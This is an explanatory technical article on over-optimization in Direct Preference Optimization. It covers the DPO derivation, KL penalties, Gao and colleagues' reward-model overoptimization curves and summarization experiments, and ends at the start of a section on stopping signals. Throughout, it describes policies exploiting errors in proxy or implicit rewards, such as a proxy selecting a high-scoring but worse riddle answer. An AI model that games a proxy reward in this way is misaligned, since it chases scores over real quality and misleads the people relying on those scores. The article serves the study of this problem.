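# Over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization: why training on fixed preference data drifts from the reference model

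## DPO, the reference policy and the meaning of over-optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgments of which of two responses to a prompt is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model (a second network that scores responses) to the judgments, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model directly on a fixed set of compared responses, using a classification loss that takes a few lines of code.

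The DPO loss includes a frozen second language model, the reference model, which the trained model is supposed to stay close to. As training continues, the trained model often drifts away from the reference, and past some point its answers get worse even though the loss keeps improving. Researchers call this over-optimization. It is surprising because DPO's inventors derived the method from an objective that explicitly penalizes distance from the reference. The derivation shows what happens to that penalty.

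### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Each training example is a preference pair: a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$, and a rejected response $y_l$, where the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose". The judge that chooses between the responses may be a person or another model. The pair records only which response won, with no score for either response and no information about any others.

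To get from wins to something like quality, RLHF and DPO both borrow a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives every response a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of a win depend on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so preference data can determine rewards only up to an added constant, which may differ between prompts. The DPO derivation uses this freedom to shift rewards.

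Real judgments need not fit the Bradley-Terry model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that they fit exactly when, for any three responses A, B and C, the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A sum to zero. Suppose raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Each comparison has log-odds of about 1, so Bradley-Terry requires log-odds of about 2 for A over C, which is 88%. If raters prefer A to C only 73% of the time, their ranking is still consistent, but Bradley-Terry does not fit. A larger network does not help, because no assignment of a single score to each response can reproduce all three percentages. This is a limit on DPO, but it is separate from drift.

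### The reference policy and KL divergence

A policy is a language model viewed as a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over complete responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning (ordinary training on good example answers), and DPO training starts from a copy of it. Rafailov and colleagues give the standard reasons for keeping the trained policy close to the reference policy. A learned reward is accurate only for responses like those that judges compared, and without this constraint the policy can lose its variety and collapse onto single high-reward answers.

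The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The logarithm inside the sum is the log-ratio of a response, which measures how much more or less likely the response is under the trained policy than under the reference. KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the trained policy. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

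Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives A a probability of 99% and B 1%, while the trained policy gives each 50%. The log-ratio of A is $\log(0.5/0.99) = -0.68$ and that of B is $\log(0.5/0.01) = 3.91$. Their average under the trained policy is $0.5\times(-0.68) + 0.5\times 3.91$, or about 1.61 nats. The drift comes from B, which the trained policy generates half the time and the reference policy only 1% of the time.

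KL divergence is not symmetric. Averaging over the reference's responses instead gives $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi) = 0.99\times 0.68 - 0.01\times 3.91$, about 0.64 nats. This is usually called forward KL, and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which RLHF penalizes, is called reverse KL. The gap between them can be much wider. If B has a probability of one in a million under the reference and still 50% under the trained policy, reverse KL rises to 6.2 nats and forward KL only to 0.69.

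Anyone monitoring a training run needs fresh samples from the trained policy to estimate reverse KL, but can estimate forward KL from stored responses typical of the reference. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that developers usually fine-tune the reference on the chosen responses, so the average log-ratio of those responses is roughly minus the forward KL. A policy can therefore look close to its reference on stored responses but be far from it on the responses it now generates.

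### From the penalized objective to the DPO loss

RLHF trains the policy to maximize reward minus a charge for drift:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of a nat. Rafailov and colleagues begin by solving this problem on paper. Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference according to reward:

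$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normalizer $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

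If the reference gives two responses equal probability and their rewards are 1 and 0, the optimal policy picks the better one 73% of the time at $\beta=1$, 88% at $\beta=0.5$ and 99.995% at $\beta=0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move far from the reference even when training works as intended. The optimal policy must score at least as well on the objective as the reference does, so its KL divergence from the reference cannot exceed its gain in expected reward over the reference, divided by $\beta$. If the learned rewards keep growing, this bound can grow with them and limit drift less.

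The formula for $\pi^*$ is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. The next step is to read it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

This expresses a reward in terms of its optimal policy. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it is a shift that Bradley-Terry ignores. Subtracting the rejected response's reward from the chosen response's reward cancels this term and leaves only probabilities that the two language models can compute.

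The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy under training and fits it to the recorded preferences by maximum likelihood. Write $m$ for the margin:

$$m = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big]$$

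Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the fixed dataset of pairs. Each of the two terms in the margin, $\beta$ times a log-ratio, is the implicit reward of a response. In principle, the rewriting loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference gives every response some probability, then every reward function, up to the harmless shift, corresponds to exactly one implicit reward.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) separates the penalty coefficient on drift, $\lambda$, from the noisiness of the annotators, $s_a$, and finds that the $\beta$ in this loss is $\lambda/s_a$. The standard derivation sets $s_a=1$. If annotators are twice as noisy as that, a DPO run at $\beta=0.1$ corresponds to an RLHF run with a penalty coefficient of 0.2. Developers aren't given $s_a$, so the same $\beta$ may restrain drift more strongly on one dataset than on another.

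### A family of losses

DPO uses the logistic function because the Bradley-Terry model does, but other functions of the margin also work. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) covers the whole family with a loss of the form $\mathbb{E}[g(m)]$, where $g$ is a convex function. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) named such methods direct alignment algorithms. Two others, IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) and SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration), recur alongside DPO in the experiments.

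| Method | $g(m)$ | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | pushes it up at every value, ever more weakly |
| IPO | $(m-1)^2$ | pushes it up to 1 and pulls it back from above 1 |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | pushes it up to 1, then has no effect |

The hinge function in the table is only the preference part of the original SLiC loss, which also has a supervised fine-tuning term, as Tang and colleagues note. IPO's scale also differs between papers. The table's form sets the target for the difference of log-ratios at $1/\beta$, while *BPO* (2024), a paper on online training, sets it at $1/(2\beta)$. At $\beta=0.1$ these targets are 10 and 5, so a value of $\beta$ for IPO can be carried over unchanged from one paper to another only if both use the same form.

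### What the loss responds to

The gradient of the DPO loss shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Each step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, with the pair weighted by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is its margin. (The appendix of the 2023 paper reverses the sign of the margin; the main text is correct.) At the start, the policy equals the reference, so every margin is zero and every pair has weight 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 when the margin reaches 2, and to 0.02 when it reaches 4. A pair that the implicit reward still ranks incorrectly, with a margin of −2, has weight 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

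DPO restrains the policy by shrinking the gradient on each preference pair as the policy favors $y_w$ over $y_l$ more strongly than the reference model does. The gradient contains no term for how far the policy has moved overall, or for any response outside the dataset. But a neural network shares its parameters across all responses, so each update on $y_w$ and $y_l$ also changes the probabilities of many other responses, and the loss does not measure those changes.

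For each preference pair, the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. Suppose training raises the chosen response's log-ratio to 1 and lowers the rejected response's to −1. The loss would be the same if they had fallen to −3 and −5, because the difference is 2 in both cases. In the second case, however, the chosen response has only about a twentieth of its probability under the reference model, and the rejected response has less than a hundredth. Because probabilities sum to one, the probability they lost has moved to responses outside the pair.

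Wills and colleagues define contextual preference accuracy as the share of comparisons in which the policy has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, compared with the reference. This accuracy falls short of its best possible value by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the excess loss, so driving the loss to its minimum also brings the accuracy to its best value. They are explicit that this does not guarantee better generated responses, since both responses in a pair may lose probability while their ratio shifts toward the preferred one.

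Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, also point out that the DPO loss can fall while the policy still prefers the rejected response. This happens, for example, when the reference makes the rejected response 148 times as likely as the chosen one and training cuts that to 7 times, which makes the margin positive. They conclude that DPO matches RLHF only where the reference is good enough for the RLHF optimum to prefer every chosen response. As stated, this seems too strong. The substitution in DPO's derivation is valid whatever the reference prefers, and, as they grant, the exact RLHF optimum can also still prefer a rejected response when the reference leans heavily towards it. They are still right to warn that a falling loss means only that the policy has improved relative to the reference on these pairs.

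### Over-optimization and overfitting

Over-optimization is further optimization that increases drift from the reference model while the true quality of the responses stalls or falls. True quality has to be measured separately from the loss, most often by a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline response. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) reports that in DPO the training loss improves but generation quality does not improve with it, and the model may end up worse than it was before training.

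Over-optimization differs from overfitting. An overfitted model has learned accidental features of its training examples, so it does well on those and badly on new examples from the same source. A held-out set reveals the problem, and more data of the same kind reduces it. In over-optimization, the problem is with examples from a different source, the policy itself. As the policy drifts, it starts to produce responses unlike any that the judges compared, and a fixed dataset contains no information on how the judges would have rated them. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) calls the phenomenon causal or counterfactual for this reason.

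A held-out set of preference pairs does not fix this, because those pairs come from the same source as the training pairs. The loss on them measures how well the implicit reward ranks the old responses. Barla and colleagues therefore warn against using validation loss to decide when to stop training.

The gap between the preference data and the starting policy varies from project to project. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues laid out in 2023, the reference model generates the responses that judges compare. But developers often reuse public datasets. Barla and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4. A small model trained on UltraFeedback learns from comparisons between responses it might never have generated, so the data represent even the starting policy poorly, before any drift.

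Estimation error alone is enough to cause harm, even when the preference model is correct. Huang and colleagues and Barla and colleagues both assume that Bradley-Terry holds exactly, and over-optimization still appears in their analyses. Suppose two responses have almost equal estimated rewards, but the slightly higher estimate rests on very little evidence and the lower one on a lot. A cautious learner would choose the response with the lower estimate. RLHF and DPO both treat the estimates as true and lean towards the response with the higher one. Over an enormous space of possible responses, this draws the policy towards those whose rewards the data happen to overstate.

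### Where the KL penalty went

In the first experiments, the penalty seemed to work. Rafailov and colleagues had a GPT-2 model complete the openings of film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, so they could compute reward and KL divergence from the reference model exactly as the theory defines them. Across 22 training runs of several methods, DPO gave the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. The conditions were favourable because the fine-tuned model had itself written the responses, four for each of 25,000 openings, and the classifier had labelled all six pairs from each set of four. Rafailov and colleagues end the paper by asking how over-optimization would show up in DPO, and whether a slight late dip in one of DPO's win-rate curves was already an example.

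Later experiments on summaries and dialogue showed that DPO does over-optimize, which Rafailov and colleagues called puzzling in 2024. DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, and it is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, yet the policy still drifts from the reference model.

The derivation of DPO partly explains this drift. Its guarantee applies to the exact optimum and assumes that the reference distribution covers all responses, but actual training takes a finite number of gradient steps on a finite number of preference pairs. The DPO loss also has no separate KL term, and $\beta$ only scales the margin.

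Tang and colleagues show what is left of the penalty by expanding the loss for small margins. For DPO the expansion is

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) \approx 0.69 - \frac{m}{2} + \frac{m^2}{8}$$

The middle term rewards a larger margin. The last term grows with the square of the margin, so it acts as a penalty that keeps the policy near the reference, but it is averaged over pairs in the dataset. The gradient of the true KL divergence also comes from a squared log-ratio, but one averaged over responses sampled from the current policy. Both penalties are minimized at the reference policy, but they may differ elsewhere. The approximation also fails at large margins, because the quadratic starts rising at $m=2$ while the actual DPO loss keeps falling.

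RLHF also over-optimizes, even though it samples from the policy throughout training and penalizes drift on those samples. This suggests that DPO's drift does not come only from applying the penalty to the wrong responses. Huang and colleagues take it as a sign that the KL penalty is too weak even when training applies it as intended.

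## Over-optimization against a separate reward model in RLHF

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured over-optimization in RLHF before DPO existed. It tracked the true quality of a model's answers as optimization raised their score under a learned reward model. The experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, so the model sizes and numerical results reflect that period, but Rafailov and colleagues later fitted the same curve to DPO.

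### A gold reward model in place of people

Plotting true quality during optimization requires judging answers at many points, and small differences take many judgments to detect. To avoid the cost of human judges, Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model. They called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as the true quality of the answers.

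The researchers scored pairs of answers from the policy with the gold model and always labelled the higher-scoring answer as the winner. They kept a tenth of the resulting 100,000 labelled pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. A proxy approximates the gold model from a finite number of labels, just as an ordinary reward model approximates the judgments of human raters. The optimization used only the proxy's scores, but the researchers could check the gold score at any point.

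Most experiments started from a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, which the researchers optimized in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy generates $n$ answers to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. No weights change, but the selected answers follow a new distribution, whose KL divergence from the policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. That is 1.4 nats for $n=10$ and 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual algorithm in RLHF. The researchers set the KL penalty to zero in all but one PPO experiment.

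One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With $n=10$, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With $n=100$, it picked a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With $n=30{,}000$, it picked an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Scores for single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow a smooth curve.

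### The two curves and the peak

Let $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$, and let $R$ be the gain in average gold score over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. Gao and colleagues found that these forms fit:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and may differ between proxies. Here $\beta$ is a fitted constant, not the KL coefficient of the RLHF objective, which was zero in almost all the reinforcement learning runs.

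To find the peak of the reinforcement learning curve, set its derivative to zero:

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \log d^* = \frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

The second derivative is $-\beta/d$, which is negative, so this is a maximum. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, values chosen for easy arithmetic, then $\log d^*=1$ and $d^*=2.72$. The KL divergence at the peak is 7.4 nats, and the gain there is 1.36. The gain falls to 1.23 at 16 nats and to zero at 55 nats, where the policy is no better than at the start. If $\beta$ is 0.4 instead, the peak moves to 20 nats and the gain there rises to 1.79. The position of the peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, so a modest improvement in the proxy can allow much more drift before the gain starts to fall.

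The best-of-$n$ curve is better supported than the reinforcement learning curve. The researchers chose its form using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it still held when they tested it up to $n=60{,}000$, about 10 nats. They picked the reinforcement learning curve from several candidates, and it must be wrong near the start because its slope there is infinite. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ removes the infinite slope, but the resulting curve extrapolated less accurately.

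Larger proxies gave better results. In the reinforcement learning runs, the same $\alpha$ fit every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell steadily as the proxy grew. More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons brought no improvement, but training on 8,000 different ones did. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

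Gao and colleagues expect that most of the fall in the gold score comes from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, though they did not test this separately. If longer answers are always better in the training data, for example, a proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Random noise would not explain the fall if the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for a high proxy score would then select equally for quality and noise, so the gold score would rise half as fast as the proxy score and never fall.

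They also used the curve to estimate how much fresh labels would help. Suppose developers split a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model on new comparisons before each. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the final gain increases by $\beta d\log k$. In the example above, four rounds would raise the gain at $d=2.72$ from 1.36 to 3.24. The researchers left these strong assumptions for others to check.

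### What the KL penalty changed

In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty while keeping the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters. With a larger penalty, the policy settled at a smaller KL divergence. At a given KL divergence, a larger penalty raised the proxy score but didn't change the gold score, so the penalty acted like stopping the run early.

In the worked example, a penalty could hold the policy at 7.4 nats and prevent the decline, but it could not raise the peak above 1.36. This fits Huang and colleagues' view that the penalty is too weak. It also suggests that, in DPO, restoring a true KL penalty would let developers control where the drift stops without improving the quality available at each distance from the reference model.

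The researchers warned that this result may be sensitive to training settings. The runs without a penalty were also still restrained, because PPO limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself, which slows its drift from the starting point. The researchers did not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty.

### Theory from 2026

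Gao and colleagues found their curves by trial and error. Two theoretical papers from 2026 explain parts of them. Below, $\lambda$ denotes the KL penalty coefficient, to distinguish it from the fitted $\beta$.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate how much reward the best possible policy can gain. Under the optimal policy $\pi^*$, the log-ratio of a response is $r/\lambda - \log Z$. Its average over the optimal policy's responses is the reverse KL divergence, and its average over the reference's responses is minus the forward KL divergence. Subtracting one average from the other removes $\log Z$:

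$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] = \lambda\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^*)\big]$$

The sum in brackets is called the Jeffreys divergence. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses with rewards 1 and 0, the optimal policy at $\lambda=1$ picks the better one 73% of the time, so the average reward rises by 0.23. The reverse KL divergence is 0.11 nats and the forward one is 0.12, which also add up to 0.23.

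Monteiro Paes and colleagues present this as a correction to the idea that reward grows with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, but they go too far in describing that growth as an upper bound that no policy can reach. The optimal policy reaches it when rewards under the reference are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is $\sigma$, the policy gains $\sigma^2/\lambda$ at a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\lambda^2)$, so the gain is exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. For many other reward distributions, the square root is only a bound.

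They also derive the optimal policy when the reward is a flawed proxy. It is the optimal policy for the gold reward with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{\text{error}/\lambda}$ and then rescaled, where the error is the proxy score minus the gold score. If the proxy overrates a response by 1, the factor is 2.7 at $\lambda=1$ and about 22,000 at $\lambda=0.1$. The factor grows exponentially in $1/\lambda$, but the loss in gold reward may not, so their conclusion that a weak penalty makes proxy errors exponentially more damaging does not always hold. If the proxy and the gold reward agree on which response is best, both policies settle on that response as $\lambda$ shrinks, and the loss disappears.

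In experiments on summarization and safe replies, best-of-$n$ came close to the theoretical limit at every KL divergence, while PPO and GRPO, a related reinforcement learning algorithm, stayed well below it. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' 2022 finding that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ both to improve the gold score and to damage it. Changes to a policy that are unrelated to quality also add to its KL divergence, so ten nats of drift under PPO is not the same amount of optimization as ten nats under DPO.

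How far a policy can usefully drift also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study this in a simplified model, in which every response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward and each prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all responses relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, they prove that no policy can gain more than

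$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the most anyone can do is choose the best of those $2pM$. The best of $N$ normal draws lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average, so drift beyond $K\approx\log(pM)$ gains nothing. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this limit by only about 0.7 nats.

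Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold reward depends on the amount of preference data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. A curve in $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the finding that the peak rises very slowly with more data. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy in these tests and left policy training to later work.

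Their theorem explains the rise and the levelling off, but not the fall. The proxy in their proof scores each response at its expected gold reward given the data, so a response that nobody compared gets only an average score. Optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers the expected gold reward. For the fall to occur, the proxy has to overrate unfamiliar responses, as Gao and colleagues suspected.

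### How DPO differs

In RLHF the proxy reward is a separate network, which developers usually freeze before they train the policy. In DPO the proxy is the implicit reward, which is part of the policy and changes with every training step. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) sets out a consequence of this in its appendix. If we put the implicit reward of a policy $\pi$ into the penalized RLHF objective and let $q$ be any candidate policy, the reference cancels:

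$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

The maximum is at $q=\pi$, so at every moment of DPO training the policy is already the exact optimum for its own implicit reward. This is true of even a terrible policy, so it does not guarantee quality. But it does mean that a DPO policy, unlike an RLHF policy, does not climb towards the maximum of a fixed proxy. Any error in the implicit reward is immediately an error in the policy. The implicit reward may also be a poorer estimate than a separate reward model. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues in which the implicit reward generalized significantly worse to unfamiliar data than separate reward models did.

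RLHF also uses its proxy reward model to score the policy's own samples. This lets the policy exploit the reward model's mistakes, but it also allows correction, since a strange response with a low score becomes less likely. DPO generates no responses during training, so if probability shifts to a strange response outside the dataset, there is no score to counter the shift.

RLHF measures KL divergence on the policy's fresh samples, while DPO computes log-ratios only for the stored pairs. In Gao and colleagues' runs, however, penalizing KL divergence on fresh samples did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. If online training does better than offline training, scoring fresh samples may matter more than applying the KL penalty to them.

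### When the two methods have the same optimum

Under ideal conditions, these differences do not affect the result. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that RLHF and DPO both reach the best policy if comparisons are unlimited, optimization is exact, the reward model can represent the true reward, and the policy network can represent the optimal policy. The proof also assumes that the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the reference model has full support, meaning that it gives every response some probability, so unlimited samples from it eventually include them all.

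According to a theorem in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), the two methods produce the same policy from the same dataset, even a finite one, if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards and optimization is exact. The theorem covers a version of the objective with no reference policy, in which a bonus for variety replaces the KL penalty. The resulting policy may still be bad, because both methods have fitted the same limited data.

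In practice, most of these conditions fail. A language model gives almost every response some tiny probability, so full support roughly holds in theory. But full support helps only if the data are unlimited, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that real preference datasets cover a minuscule part of the space of prompts and responses. In public datasets such as UltraFeedback, the responses also aren't sampled from the reference model.

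Whether RLHF or DPO does better also depends on which model is not expressive enough. Shi and colleagues show that if the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent the optimum, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes strictly better. RLHF searches for the best available policy under the true objective, while DPO searches for the policy whose log-ratios best predict the comparisons. If only the reward model is too weak, DPO has the advantage because it learns from the preferences directly. This could happen in practice, since InstructGPT paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

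With limited data, the two methods can perform differently even when both models are expressive enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model that uses this sparsity has an error of order $k\log d/n$, up to smaller logarithmic factors, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. The log-ratios in DPO mix the reward with properties of the policy, so they can be complex even when the reward is simple. The example is artificial and does not show how large the gap is for language models.

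RLHF, like DPO, fails to optimize its objective exactly. In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, PPO remained far from the optimum of its objective even after an extensive search over training settings.

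## Summarization experiments: quality rises and then falls as DPO training continues

In 2024 Rafailov and colleagues tested whether direct alignment algorithms show the same rise and fall in quality that Gao and colleagues had measured in RLHF. Their main task was summarizing Reddit posts. They used the TL;DR dataset, which has about 92,000 pairs of summaries in which people had marked the better one.

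The researchers used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of openly released language models. They fine-tuned each one on TL;DR to obtain a reference policy, then trained it further with DPO, IPO or SLiC at seven values of $\beta$, for a total of 63 combinations. Each run lasted one epoch, or a single pass over the pairs. The researchers also examined four intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

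To estimate quality, each model summarized 256 posts held out from training, and GPT-4 Turbo compared each summary with the one in the dataset, with the two in random order. A win rate from 256 comparisons has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the pattern across many runs is stronger evidence than any single figure.

### Win rate against drift

The researchers varied $\beta$ to produce different amounts of drift. A pair's weight in the DPO gradient falls to 0.12 only when the gap between its two log-ratios reaches $2/\beta$. That gap is 4 nats at $\beta=0.5$, 20 nats at $\beta=0.1$ and 200 nats at $\beta=0.01$. With a small $\beta$, the pairs therefore keep almost their full weight long after the policy has moved away from the reference. The final KL divergence clearly depended on $\beta$ under all three losses.

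For DPO, IPO and SLiC, allowing more drift from the reference model, measured by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, raised the summaries' win rate up to a point and then lowered it.

The same thing happened within single runs. Most runs with a small $\beta$ reached their best win rate in the first quarter of the epoch, and then the win rate fell while KL divergence kept rising almost continuously. The researchers used batches of 128 pairs, so an epoch has about 720 updates and the best checkpoint came by about the 180th. The learning rate was still rising to its full value for the first 150 updates. The peak was early, but its exact position is uncertain because each run had so few checkpoints.

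The model trains on each pair only once during the first epoch, so the decline in that epoch can't come from repeated training on the same pairs, which is the usual cause of overfitting.

### The choice of loss and the size of the model

IPO drifted less than DPO and SLiC at the same $\beta$ and over-optimized less. This roughly matches the argument in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, which introduced IPO, that DPO would enforce the KL constraint poorly because its loss rewards an ever larger margin.

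SLiC complicates that argument because its loss also stops rewarding larger margins beyond a fixed target, yet it over-optimized about as much as DPO. A possible reason is that only IPO pulls a margin back when updates on other pairs push it past the target. Rafailov and colleagues did not test this explanation.

At the same $\beta$, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further than the larger ones, produced worse summaries and began to over-optimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimization, and with IPO it showed little or none.

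In RLHF, by contrast, the size of the proxy reward model mattered much more than the size of the policy. The two results are consistent because a larger DPO policy also means a larger proxy. Rafailov and colleagues lacked the computing power to train larger models, so their data don't show whether over-optimization keeps decreasing as models grow.

### How well Gao and colleagues' curve fits

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the curve Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning to their own results, replacing the gold reward with the GPT-4 win rate. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic function of the KL divergence.

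However, a quadratic in $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the shape of the best-of-$n$ curve, fit about as well, so these data cannot distinguish between the two shapes that Gao and colleagues described. The constants are also hard to compare between the two studies because Gao and colleagues measured a gain that starts at zero, whereas a win rate starts above zero and cannot exceed 100%. The fit supports a win rate that rises and then falls smoothly with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, but it is weak evidence that DPO and RLHF over-optimize by the same mechanism.

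### Loss and accuracy as stopping signals

Developers who train with DPO usually monitor the loss and the implicit-reward accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a positive margin. Wills and colleagues call the second metric contextual preference accuracy. If either metric tracked the win rate, developers could use it to decide when to stop training, without generating or judging new responses.

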